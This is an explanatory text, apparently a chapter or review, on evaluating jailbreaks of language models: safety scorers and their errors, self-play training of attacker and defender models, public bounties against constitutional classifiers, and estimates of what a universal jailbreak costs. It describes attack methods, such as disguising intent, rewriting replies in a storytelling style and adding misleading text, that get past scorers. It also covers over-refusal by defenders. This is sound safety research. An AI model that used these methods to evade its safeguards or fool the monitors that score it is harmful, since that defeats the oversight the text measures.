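Rewording a reply can change a scorer's error rates even when the meaning stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety scorers on 100 replies, half of them harmful, then had a language model rewrite the replies in other styles. A person labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly.

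| Scorer | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Harmful replies missed, storytelling style |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% |

The storytelling style made three of the four scorers miss more harmful replies, which makes the defender look more successful than it is. For the fourth, Llama Guard, the false positive rate rose instead, from 12 to 18 per cent. The test had only 50 harmful replies, so the largest change (24 percentage points, for HarmBench) amounts to 12 replies. In a separate test, text added to the replies to mislead the scorers made WildGuard, the most accurate of the four, miss every harmful reply.

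Changes like these can make the corrected estimate less accurate than the raw count. If all replies have the storytelling style and half are harmful, HarmBench flags 39 per cent of replies, and correcting with its error rates for the original style lowers the estimate to 26 per cent. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of successes differs between the labelled sample and the test, but it needs the scorer's error rates to stay the same.

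### Comparison with human graders in 2026

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a much larger set of human labels. People rated 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under five attacks, from 1 for outright refusal to 5 for full compliance. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four scorers did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. HarmBench had almost no bias in Souly and colleagues' test, but here its accuracy fell to 45 per cent for one combination of attack and target model.

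The choice of replies explains some of this result. Because labelling is expensive, people rated only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. The sample therefore contained few of the plain refusals that most scorers get right, and a scorer that works much like StrongREJECT would repeat its mistakes. Grading the output of a long search is similarly hard, but grading typical replies is much easier.

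People judged only 1,437 of the replies harmful, or about 22 per cent (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). Even a fairly good scorer can produce such a low figure if real jailbreaks are rare. A scorer with a TPR of 80 per cent and an FPR of 2 per cent would produce it if about one reply in 140 were a real jailbreak.

The human labels have their own bias. The raters judged whether the model complied, so they could count a program that doesn't run as harmful. If they had also required the response to be useful, some of the scorers' correct verdicts would have been false positives.

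The errors also changed which attack looked best. In the paper's main comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal had the highest success rate by the automated count. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. This adjustment is too severe for goals with several flagged replies. If each flagged reply independently has a 22 per cent chance of being a real jailbreak, a goal with five has a 71 per cent chance of at least one. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first.

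### When the same scorer guides and grades

If the evaluator uses the attacker's judge to grade responses, the judge's false successes count as jailbreaks, including any that a defence like Gong and colleagues' is designed to cause. PAIR's scorer had a bias of +0.15 in Souly and colleagues' test, so a researcher who used that scorer to evaluate PAIR would probably overstate its success.

Optimization pressure on the scorer may also grow as an attack continues. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked replies throughout several attacks and found no clear rise in human ratings of their harmfulness. The attacks may have been partly optimizing for quirks of their scoring signals.

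Sharing a model between the attack and the scorer doesn't always inflate the measured success rate, however. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B as their rubric-based scorer and as a component of two attacks. In one attack it wrote the prompts, and the success rate was 53 per cent under the rubric and 7 per cent under the separate classifier. In the other, PAIR, it judged each attempt, and the success rate was 21 per cent under the rubric and 46 per cent under the classifier. The scorers differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of sharing a model.

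### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a held-out scorer, which grades the final replies but plays no part in the search. In the example with 100 goals, a second scorer with the same 2 per cent FPR and independent errors would accept about two of the 87 false successes. If it instead accepted half of the replies that the first scorer wrongly accepted, about 43 would remain.

Scorers seem to share many of their mistakes. One of the four scorers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* was right on only 17 per cent of the replies that the other three had all misjudged. Chouldechova and colleagues found that measured success fell only modestly when a separate scorer, rather than the grader itself, chose the best reply in a search. The grader and the scorer had similar training, on different data from the same source, so without independent labels it is impossible to tell whether they agreed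 because the replies were harmful or because they made the same errors.

A held-out scorer also can't find a jailbreak that the attack never reached. If the attacker's judge wrongly marks the tenth try as a success and the search stops, nobody finds out whether the eleventh would have worked. Continuing to the end of the query budget and saving every reply avoids this problem but uses more queries.

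Human graders can find errors that the scorers share if they sample from the replies the search selected. A random sample of all replies would mostly contain easy failures. To find missed jailbreaks, people also have to read replies that the scorer rejected, which is slow. If one rejected reply in 1,000 is a real jailbreak, a random sample of 200 has only an 18 per cent chance of containing one. Human graders may also lack the expertise to tell whether technical instructions would work.

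A rubric based on usefulness helps exclude empty jailbreaks, but a specific and convincing reply can still be wrong. StrongREJECT instructs the scorer to choose the higher rating when in doubt, which favours the attacker in borderline cases. Usefulness is also the wrong standard for some harms. A threatening letter, for example, can do harm without containing useful information.

The scorer may not follow the rubric, either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 scorers in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The scorers could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe. A tester who writes a new definition of harm therefore has to check that the scorer applies it.

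The most direct test is whether the output helps someone complete a real task. Testers can run a program in an isolated environment, or compare an answer with a known correct one. Souly and colleagues made grading easier by choosing questions that a person with internet access could write a good answer to within an hour. A correct answer then shows that the safeguards failed, but it may give the attacker little that a web search wouldn't. Harder questions with known answers come closer to measuring real help, although answering a question about a dangerous process is still much easier than carrying it out. Testers can let volunteers attempt a harmless substitute for the process, but how much they learn depends on how realistic the substitute is.

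## Training attacker and defender models against a common scorer

Developers can also use a scorer to train an attacker model and a defender model together. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers it, and the scorer rates the exchange. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both models so that each becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that received high scores for it. After many rounds, developers keep the defender and can use the attacker for red-teaming.

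In this training loop, the score is both a signal and the models' payoff, so the models also learn the scorer's errors. When the scorer misses a harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it.

### The Red Teaming Game

The simplest version of the loop trains only the attacker, against a fixed defender. In an example from Ma and colleagues, 54.7 per cent of such an attacker's prompts were about stealing and 23.1 per cent were about killing. This narrowing, called mode collapse, is to be expected, because an attacker does best by repeating whatever works against a defender that never learns.

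The Red Teaming Game (2023) lets both the attacker and the defender learn over several rounds of dialogue. At the game's lower level, a model builds a sentence one token at a time. At the upper level, the two models take turns, and each sentence is one move.

Ma and colleagues look for an approximate equilibrium by keeping a population of models with different strategies. They treat the choice among these models as a smaller game, solve it for the best mixture, and keep improving the population to reduce exploitability. Exploitability is how much an opponent could gain by playing the best reply to the mixture, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

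They argue that the game needs a population of models because it has what game theorists call a spinning top structure, in which strategies of middling strength beat one another in cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors. An attacker trained only against the latest defender could cycle through the same strategies forever.

### One model playing both sides

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, do without the population. In their system, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both roles:

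1. The attacker receives a plain request, which may be harmful or benign, and rewrites it so that its intent is harder to judge.
2. The defender answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A classifier decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. These three labels set the rewards, and training updates the model in both roles.

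The defender gains *h* for a harmless answer and loses *h* for a harmful one. It also gains *f* for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses *f* for doing the opposite. The attacker's payoff is the negative of this total, apart from small bonuses for following the required format and preserving the original intent. Training includes benign prompts because a defender trained only on harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

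### Why every answer is safe at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game. The scorer gives −1 to an unsafe answer, 0 to a refusal, and something between 0 and 1 to any other safe answer. The defender wants a high score and the attacker wants a low one. According to the theorem, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe at a Nash equilibrium. The proof is by contradiction:

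1. Suppose the defender would give an unsafe answer to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, and the average score would be −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by changing strategy, so the average score must already be −1.
4. But the defender could refuse everything and get 0.
5. The defender would therefore gain by changing strategy, so this was not an equilibrium.

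The proof works even if the attacker never sends the dangerous prompt at equilibrium, because the option of sending it is enough.

However, language models usually choose their words partly at random, and *MAGIC* points out that the theorem then limits only the average score for each prompt. Suppose there are two prompts. No safe answer to the first scores better than a refusal, while a helpful answer to the second scores 1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender always refuses it. If the second prompt arrived, the defender would give a helpful answer half the time and an unsafe one half the time, for an average score of 0. The attacker has no reason to switch to the second prompt, and the defender has no reason to improve an answer it never gives, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though the defender's answer to the second prompt would sometimes be unsafe.

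*MAGIC* closes this gap by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Such a defender is safe because it never gives an answer with a negative score when refusing would score higher. This is true even without an attacker, whose role is to find the prompts on which a real defender still falls short.

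Without the small bonuses, the rewards that Liu and colleagues used in training also close the gap. The defender can earn at most *h* + *f* on any prompt, and at equilibrium it earns this on every prompt the attacker sends. If any other prompt earned the defender less on average, the attacker would switch to it. The defender must therefore refuse every harmful prompt every time and give every benign prompt a harmless answer. This also rules out a defender that refuses everything, which the simplified theorem allows.

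Liu and colleagues describe a version of the game in which the defender may not refuse benign prompts, and state that their theorem applies to it unchanged. But step 4 of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this version forbids. The proof can be repaired if every prompt has at least one safe answer that the rules permit.

### What the theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues note that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Their experiments suggest that training doesn't reach it. A Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters gave harmful answers to 86 per cent of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection, before training and to 49 per cent afterwards. The theorem covers all of those prompts, so the trained model was still far from equilibrium.

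The proof also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. A trained attacker produces readable rewrites of the requests it receives, and a training penalty discourages it from moving far from the original model. If the attacker would never write a certain prompt, the defender can keep answering that prompt badly without any loss in payoff.

In the theorem, "safe" means only that the scorer rates the answer as safe. If the scorer overlooks one kind of harm, a defender can reach a perfect equilibrium and still cause that harm every time someone asks. The simplified game may even reward this, since a helpful answer scores higher than a refusal.

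Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that their gains don't depend on one scorer. When they trained the seven-billion-parameter model with a different classifier, it did better than before on 8 of 11 safety and compliance measures, including several that the old classifier graded. Other judges also found fewer successful attacks after training. These checks make it unlikely that the model had just learned one classifier's quirks, but they can't rule out errors that all the scorers share.

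The learning attacker seems to help. After a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained against a fixed set of attacks, 50.5 per cent of WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded, compared with 37.2 per cent after self-play. On DAN, another collection of adversarial prompts, the two were almost equal, at 10.4 and 10.6 per cent. Self-play also made the attacks more varied. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic 86.3 per cent of the time, while no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of the self-play attacker's prompts.

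### Separate models and a non-zero-sum game

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to both the shared model and the zero-sum payoffs. A model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender, so their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. Getting gibberish is much easier than getting harmful help, and a defender learns little about safety by learning to resist it.

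AdvGame instead gives the attacker a goal of its own, which is to make the defender comply when the original request is harmful and steer away from the request when it is benign. Gibberish does not help with either. The scorer picks the better of two answers, since language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at giving each a number.

Paulus and colleagues argue that this game has exactly one equilibrium, because the defender's best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. In their argument, the defender's ideal strategy can depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, but the defender they train sees only the rewritten prompt. A question about which cleaning products one should never mix could be a fair rewrite of a harmful or a harmless request. The defender's best answer then depends on how often the attacker uses the question for each,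 which is part of the attacker's strategy.

Even at this equilibrium, the defender wouldn't be perfectly safe. AdvGame penalises both models for moving away from their starting points, and the best strategy under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

exp(*R*/β),

where *R* is the answer's reward and β the strength of the penalty. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. If a safe answer earned 1 more than an unsafe one, the odds of the unsafe answer would fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that originally gave the unsafe answer 30 per cent of the time would still give it about once in 51,000 tries. The risk is small, but it never reaches zero.

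The experiments with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model help show which changes mattered. The figures are the percentage of adversarial prompts that led to harmful output, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame, full version | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker never learns to attack better | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
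| AdvGame, scorer rates each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no averaging over recent models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| AdvGame, learning algorithm closest to Self-RedTeam's | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

The last version has separate models and non-zero-sum payoffs, but outside WildJailbreak it improves only modestly on Self-RedTeam. Much of AdvGame's advantage seems to come from comparing answers in pairs and from generating training examples with a running average of recent models, which keeps learning stable. Training the attacker makes a smaller difference, though it halves the rate on WildJailbreak.

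The table also casts some doubt on Self-RedTeam's original results. Liu and colleagues reported that training cut the success rate on DAN from 39 to 22 per cent for this model. Paulus and colleagues tested the released version and found no change, and *MAGIC* found a drop of less than half a percentage point. A different scorer or model version could explain the gap.

AdvGame has drawbacks too. The share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the defender answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 100 to 94.4 per cent on Qwen. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight, which fits the Qwen result but not the Llama one.

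### Training the scorer too

*TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the evaluator along with the attacker and the defender. An evaluator that learns might keep up with new kinds of attack, but the theorem assumes fixed payoffs. If the evaluator gradually became more lenient, the defender's score would rise even if its answers stayed the same. A developer would need labels from outside the training loop to distinguish this from real progress.

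TriPlay-RL also penalises the attacker for repeating its own wording. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) object in *DACE* that an attacker can avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same trick.

### Taking turns to learn

*MAGIC* trains separate attacker and defender models in alternation, freezing each while the other learns. Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so *MAGIC* first trains the attacker on examples covering 20 rewriting strategies. The classifier that supplies the rewards also grades most of the safety tests, so those results favour the trained defender. By this classifier's grading, training cut the attack success rate on one set of adversarial prompts from 36.5 to 2.3 per cent for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

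The most informative result compares the full game with simpler kinds of training.

| Training of the defender | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Suspicious-looking benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Attacker that never learns | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Full game | 19.8% | 96.8% |

The defender trained in the full game let more attacks through than those trained with either simpler method, but it refused far fewer harmless prompts. A defender trained without an attacker seems to have learned to refuse anything that looked odd. In the game, the defender practiced on both harmful and harmless prompts in disguise, so it had to learn to tell them apart. In these results, training against a learning attacker made the defender better at this distinction, which attack success rates alone would not show.

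### Collapse and forgetting

*MAGIC* also reports that training settles into an equilibrium, because its attackers eventually make little progress against its defenders. But an attacker that had become worse would produce the same pattern as a strong defender.

Yu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MAGIC, tested this by running MAGIC's attacker against four models that were not used in its training. An untrained attacker succeeded on 33.5 per cent of 600 harmful requests on average. MAGIC's attacker succeeded on 43.9 per cent after 150 training steps but only 14.3 per cent after 300, less than half the untrained attacker's rate.

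DACE is a system designed to prevent two problems that, according to its developers, reinforce each other. In strategy collapse, the attacker settles on a few strategies that earn high rewards. In adversarial forgetting, the defender loses its resistance to old attacks while it trains against new ones.

To measure variety, Yu and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells, with 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. The attacker has collapsed if the entropy of its distribution over the cells, divided by the maximum possible entropy, falls below a set threshold. DACE rewards a new attack for raising the entropy of an archive of earlier successes. The reward is the increase in entropy divided by the largest increase any single attack could bring. Suppose there are only three cells, and the archive holds six attacks from the first, three from the second and one from the third. A new attack earns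 1 if it comes from the third cell, about 0.19 if it comes from the second, and nothing if it comes from the first. The attacker receives the full reward if the attack works and half of it if the attack fails.

The archive also gives the defender old attacks to practise on. For each one, DACE counts the successes *s* and failures *f* when it tries the attack again, and estimates the chance that it still works as

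(1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*).

A newly stored attack has one success and no failures, so its estimated success rate is 2/3. DACE shrinks both counts by 10 per cent every round because old evidence becomes unreliable as the defender changes. It then draws a random value from each attack's range of plausible success rates and picks the attacks with the highest values. This favours attacks that are probably still dangerous, but sometimes brings back one whose success rate is uncertain.

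DACE's attacker improved throughout training, and after 300 steps it succeeded on 67.7 per cent of requests to the four unfamiliar models. It isn't clear that greater variety explains this. Late in training it had used 88 per cent of the cells, compared with 46 per cent for MAGIC's attacker, but their entropies were almost the same (3.46 and 3.38, out of a possible 4.79), so the two barely differ by Yu and colleagues' definition of collapse. These entropies are equivalent to spreading attempts evenly over 32 and 29 cells, which suggests that DACE's attacker rarely used many of the additional cells it reached.

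Their definition of forgetting also misses an important case. Under it, a defender has forgotten only if the attacks that worked at some earlier time have a higher success rate now than they did then. Suppose an attack first works 60 per cent of the time, the defender learns to hold it to 5 per cent, and its success rate later climbs back to 50 per cent. The defender has lost most of what it learned, but the definition counts this as a ten-point improvement.

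Yu and colleagues found better support for DACE in a more direct test, which matched saved defenders against attackers from earlier rounds. None of these attackers succeeded more than 1.88 per cent of the time, so DACE's defender doesn't seem to have forgotten the attacks it was trained against.

### Attackers from outside the game

A defender's results against its training partner are a poor guide to its results against other attackers. MAGIC's defender lost to MAGIC's final attacker on 3.8 per cent of requests, to the untrained attacker on 10.5 per cent, and to DACE's attacker, which had never trained against it, on 16.3 per cent. DACE's defender shows the same pattern, losing to its training partner on 5.3 per cent of requests and to the untrained attacker on 10.3 per cent. A developer who relied on the training partner's figure would underestimate the untrained attacker's success rate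 by about half, though Yu and colleagues take that low figure as a sign of a strong defence.

Independent attack programs are a harder test. The next table gives the percentage of harmful goals each program achieved against the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Yu and colleagues took all the figures from *MAGIC* except those for DACE.

| Attack | Before training | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
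|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25.6 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 12.2 |
| GCG | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 | 17.8 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 | 33.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 | 42.8 |
| X-Teaming | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 79.1 |

Each system improves on the one before against every attack, so the defenders have learned to resist more than the attackers they trained against. The improvement extends to GCG, which searches for strings that no person would write and no attacker in these games produces, but its size varies by attack. In tests by Paulus and colleagues, AdvGame cut PAIR's success rate from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent, while GCG still succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam.

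DACE's gains are smallest against the multi-turn attack, X-Teaming. DACE trains only on single prompts, so its defender never trained against an attacker that builds on its replies. X-Teaming is also allowed ten strategies for each goal and needs only one to work. DACE cut the success rate of a single strategy from 50.7 to 37.5 per cent, a drop of about a quarter, but it reduced the share of goals achieved by only a sixth. If the ten strategies had succeeded or failed independently, the attacker would have achieved 99 per cent of the goals. It achieved 79.1 per cent, so the defender resisted all ten strategies on about a fifth of the goals and was weak on many of the rest.

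The defenders trained in these experiments were all open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial models. They also stop learning when training ends, but a real attacker can keep adapting to them. A fixed defender could prevent such an attacker from exploiting it only if it were at the theorem's equilibrium and the scorer made no mistakes.

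## How red-team tests of deployed models fit the game

Anyone who red-teams a commercial chatbot must first settle several features of the game. The tester may know a lot or a little about the defence, may see a full reply or only a refusal, and has a limited query budget. The defender may or may not ban accounts or change its safeguards during the test. These choices affect how many jailbreaks a test finds, so results under one set of choices can be a poor guide to results under another.

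### What the attacker knows

Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A defence-unaware attacker prepares prompts against the undefended target model. A defence-aware attacker knows that a defence protects the model, but doesn't know the defence's exact rule. A rule-aware attacker knows the rule and can search for prompts that get past the whole system.

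Their own defence inserts punctuation at selected points in every prompt before the target model reads it, to disrupt the patterns that many jailbreaks rely on. They tested it on 33 open-weight models with 22 kinds of attack. On a scale from 0 (no answer) to 10 (full compliance), the most common score for replies to the attacks fell from 10 to 2. The average score for answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35.

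These attacks were all fixed prompts, so the results cover only the unaware attacker. Reš and colleagues do not claim robustness against an attacker who knows the rule. Such an attacker could work out exactly what prompt the target model would receive, because the rule always changes a given prompt in the same way.

A rule-aware attacker is the follower in a Stackelberg game, while an unaware attacker responds as if the defender had no safeguards. Most real attackers probably start somewhere in between and learn from the replies, so a large query budget can make up for some initial ignorance. The red-teamers who attacked Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' stateful monitor could see its scores and clusters, which put them close to the third level. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones.

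### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and block. Anthropic used language models to generate training examples from this list, then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies as the target model produces them, so the second can stop a reply partway through.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme for a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The reward was up to $15,000, and nobody earned it in full. The participants were adaptive attackers, because they could read each reply and revise their next attempt. They also had permission to attack,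 so they lost little except time when an attempt failed.

The prototype went 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The evidence for its robustness came from automated tests, not from those 3,000 hours. In the automated tests, it cut the share of successful jailbreak prompts from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

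Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and 339 people took part. They spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. Participants found out when they had passed a level, so they saw a version of the evaluator's grade that a real attacker wouldn't see.

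The demonstration doesn't show that its system was weaker than the prototype. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, once every 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 3,000 hours about 44 per cent of the time. The tasks and rewards also differed between the two tests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that evaluates the prompt and the reply together. The older output classifier evaluated only the reply and could miss harm that was clear only in context. A first check that uses little compute now covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. The new system refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would be about 500 refusals per million harmless requests, compared with 3,800 extra refusals under the 2025 version.

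Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the successor over 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. If universal jailbreaks turned up at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, a test of this length would find none 63 per cent of the time, so the red-teaming alone can't establish that the successor is more robust. The evidence that it refuses less is much stronger, because ordinary traffic provides far more data than red-teaming.

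Refusals can also increase again when the stakes are higher. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin around dangerous cybersecurity requests. The classifiers now allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so they also block a large fraction of low-risk security work.

### What a run of failures can show

Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts, each with the same chance *q* of success, and all of them fail. The probability of this is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting it equal to 5 per cent gives the usual upper limit on *q* with 95 per cent confidence:

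*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. With no success in 3,000 attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a million attempts would produce 1,000 successes on average. Bans would make those attempts more expensive, but with the figures from the earlier example (20 tries per account and $10 per new account), each success would cost only about $550.

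Red-team attempts are rarely independent, which makes the true limit higher. If the 3,000 attempts consist of 30 ideas with 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has in effect made 30 attempts and the limit is 9.5 per cent. Adaptive attempts cause a different problem, because *q* changes as the attacker learns. The next attempt may succeed because of what the attacker learned from the first 3,000 failures.

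For a bounty, it makes more sense to count people than prompts. If each of the 183 participants in Anthropic's bounty made one independent search, the upper limit on each person's chance of finding a universal jailbreak is about 1.6 per cent. A thousand equally skilled and determined attackers could then find up to 16 on average. Even this calculation underestimates the risk if the most capable attackers don't enter bounties.

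Tests that do find successes have a related problem when they report a rate for a single attempt, because an attacker can try many times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for each of 54 models, the chance that one attempt will break the model's safeguards. For chemical misuse, it was 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026 and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 59 per cent against the first model and 19 per cent against the second. The true figures could be lower if the successes are concentrated on a few weak spots, or higher if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in the tracker's tests.

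### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, tried to measure safeguards in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

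Timm and colleagues tested the attacks in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In each area, they first tried an attack on eight harmful requests. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the full set in any one area.

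The table shows the number of universal jailbreaks found in four models in June and July 2026, and three estimates of the cost of finding one. The last two columns give the range across all areas except biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak in any model.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found | Cost of the first, with screening | Cost of the first, without screening |
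|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206 | $719–954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581 | $1,900–6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Experience made a large difference. On Grok, 6.3 per cent of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were 1.8 and 46 per cent. The expert used general knowledge of what tends to work and did not tailor the attacks to any one model, so an attacker who targeted a single model might do better.

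The test used feedback from the models' replies only to discard weak attacks, not to revise them. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against the live target because running them at this scale would cost too much, although they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard therefore ranks models by their resistance to fixed attacks, and a model's rank could change against an attacker who adapts.

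The price depends on what the attacker wants. The first estimate divides the total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which suits someone who is collecting them. An attacker who needs only one can stop at the first, so Timm and colleagues also calculate

cost = (price per query) × (queries per candidate) × (candidates per success) × (correction for near-duplicates).

The correction is there because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks. An attacker can cut costs by a factor of about five to eleven by trying each candidate on eight requests before paying for a full test of 103.

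All the methods rank the models in the same order, but they can rank the areas differently. Cyber was the cheapest area for Grok by the first method, at $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It was the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable areas by the method with screening, at $206. None of the estimates includes the attacker's time or the cost of building the tools and replacing banned accounts.

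The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models comes from the rule of three. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95 per cent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. But the rule gives a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. The bound is also the same with and without screening, although screening saves most of the cost on the other two models, so it probably overstates what a careful attacker would have to pay.

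The scoring also made a universal jailbreak hard to recognise. In a check against human labels, the automated scorers missed about 24 per cent of real successes, so an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76 per cent on average, just above the threshold. In biology they missed 33 per cent, so the same attack would usually fall below it. If the misses were spread evenly, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks may be due as much to the scorers as to the safeguards.

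FAR.AI warns that a clean result does not prove that a model is safe, and one of its two clean results already needs qualifying. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Turning effort into risk

A price of $58 or $14,200 means little without some idea of how many people would pay it and what they would gain. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) supply this missing step in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant, and its main steps are:

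1. A red team attacks the assistant with its safeguards in place, and the developer estimates how much effort it takes to get harmful help.
2. The developer enters this estimate into an "uplift model", which also includes assumptions about how many people would attempt the harm and how much effort they would make.
3. The model estimates how much the assistant adds to the expected harm.
4. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate and responds if the risk becomes too high.

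As an example with invented numbers, suppose 200 people a year would attempt some harmful project, and the assistant's full help would raise each person's chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent. Without safeguards, the assistant would add four successes a year. If getting the help takes 30 days of work and only 5 per cent of the 200 would persist that long, ten people get it, and the assistant adds 0.2 successes a year.

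The result depends heavily on the assumption that the red team is as good as the attackers. If a real attacker could do the same work in three days, and 40 per cent of the 200 would persist for three days, 80 people would get the help and the assistant would add 1.6 successes a year. Developers can pay for a better red team, but they have no good way to observe how long people with harmful plans would keep trying.

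A safety case built on individual effort also has to allow for attackers sharing what they find. If one person spends 30 days on a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, the other 199 may need only a few minutes. The added risk goes back up to four successes a year until the developer blocks the jailbreak. The developer therefore has to revise its risk estimate as soon as a method becomes public, even if the safeguards have not changed.

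### Rating how much a jailbreak matters

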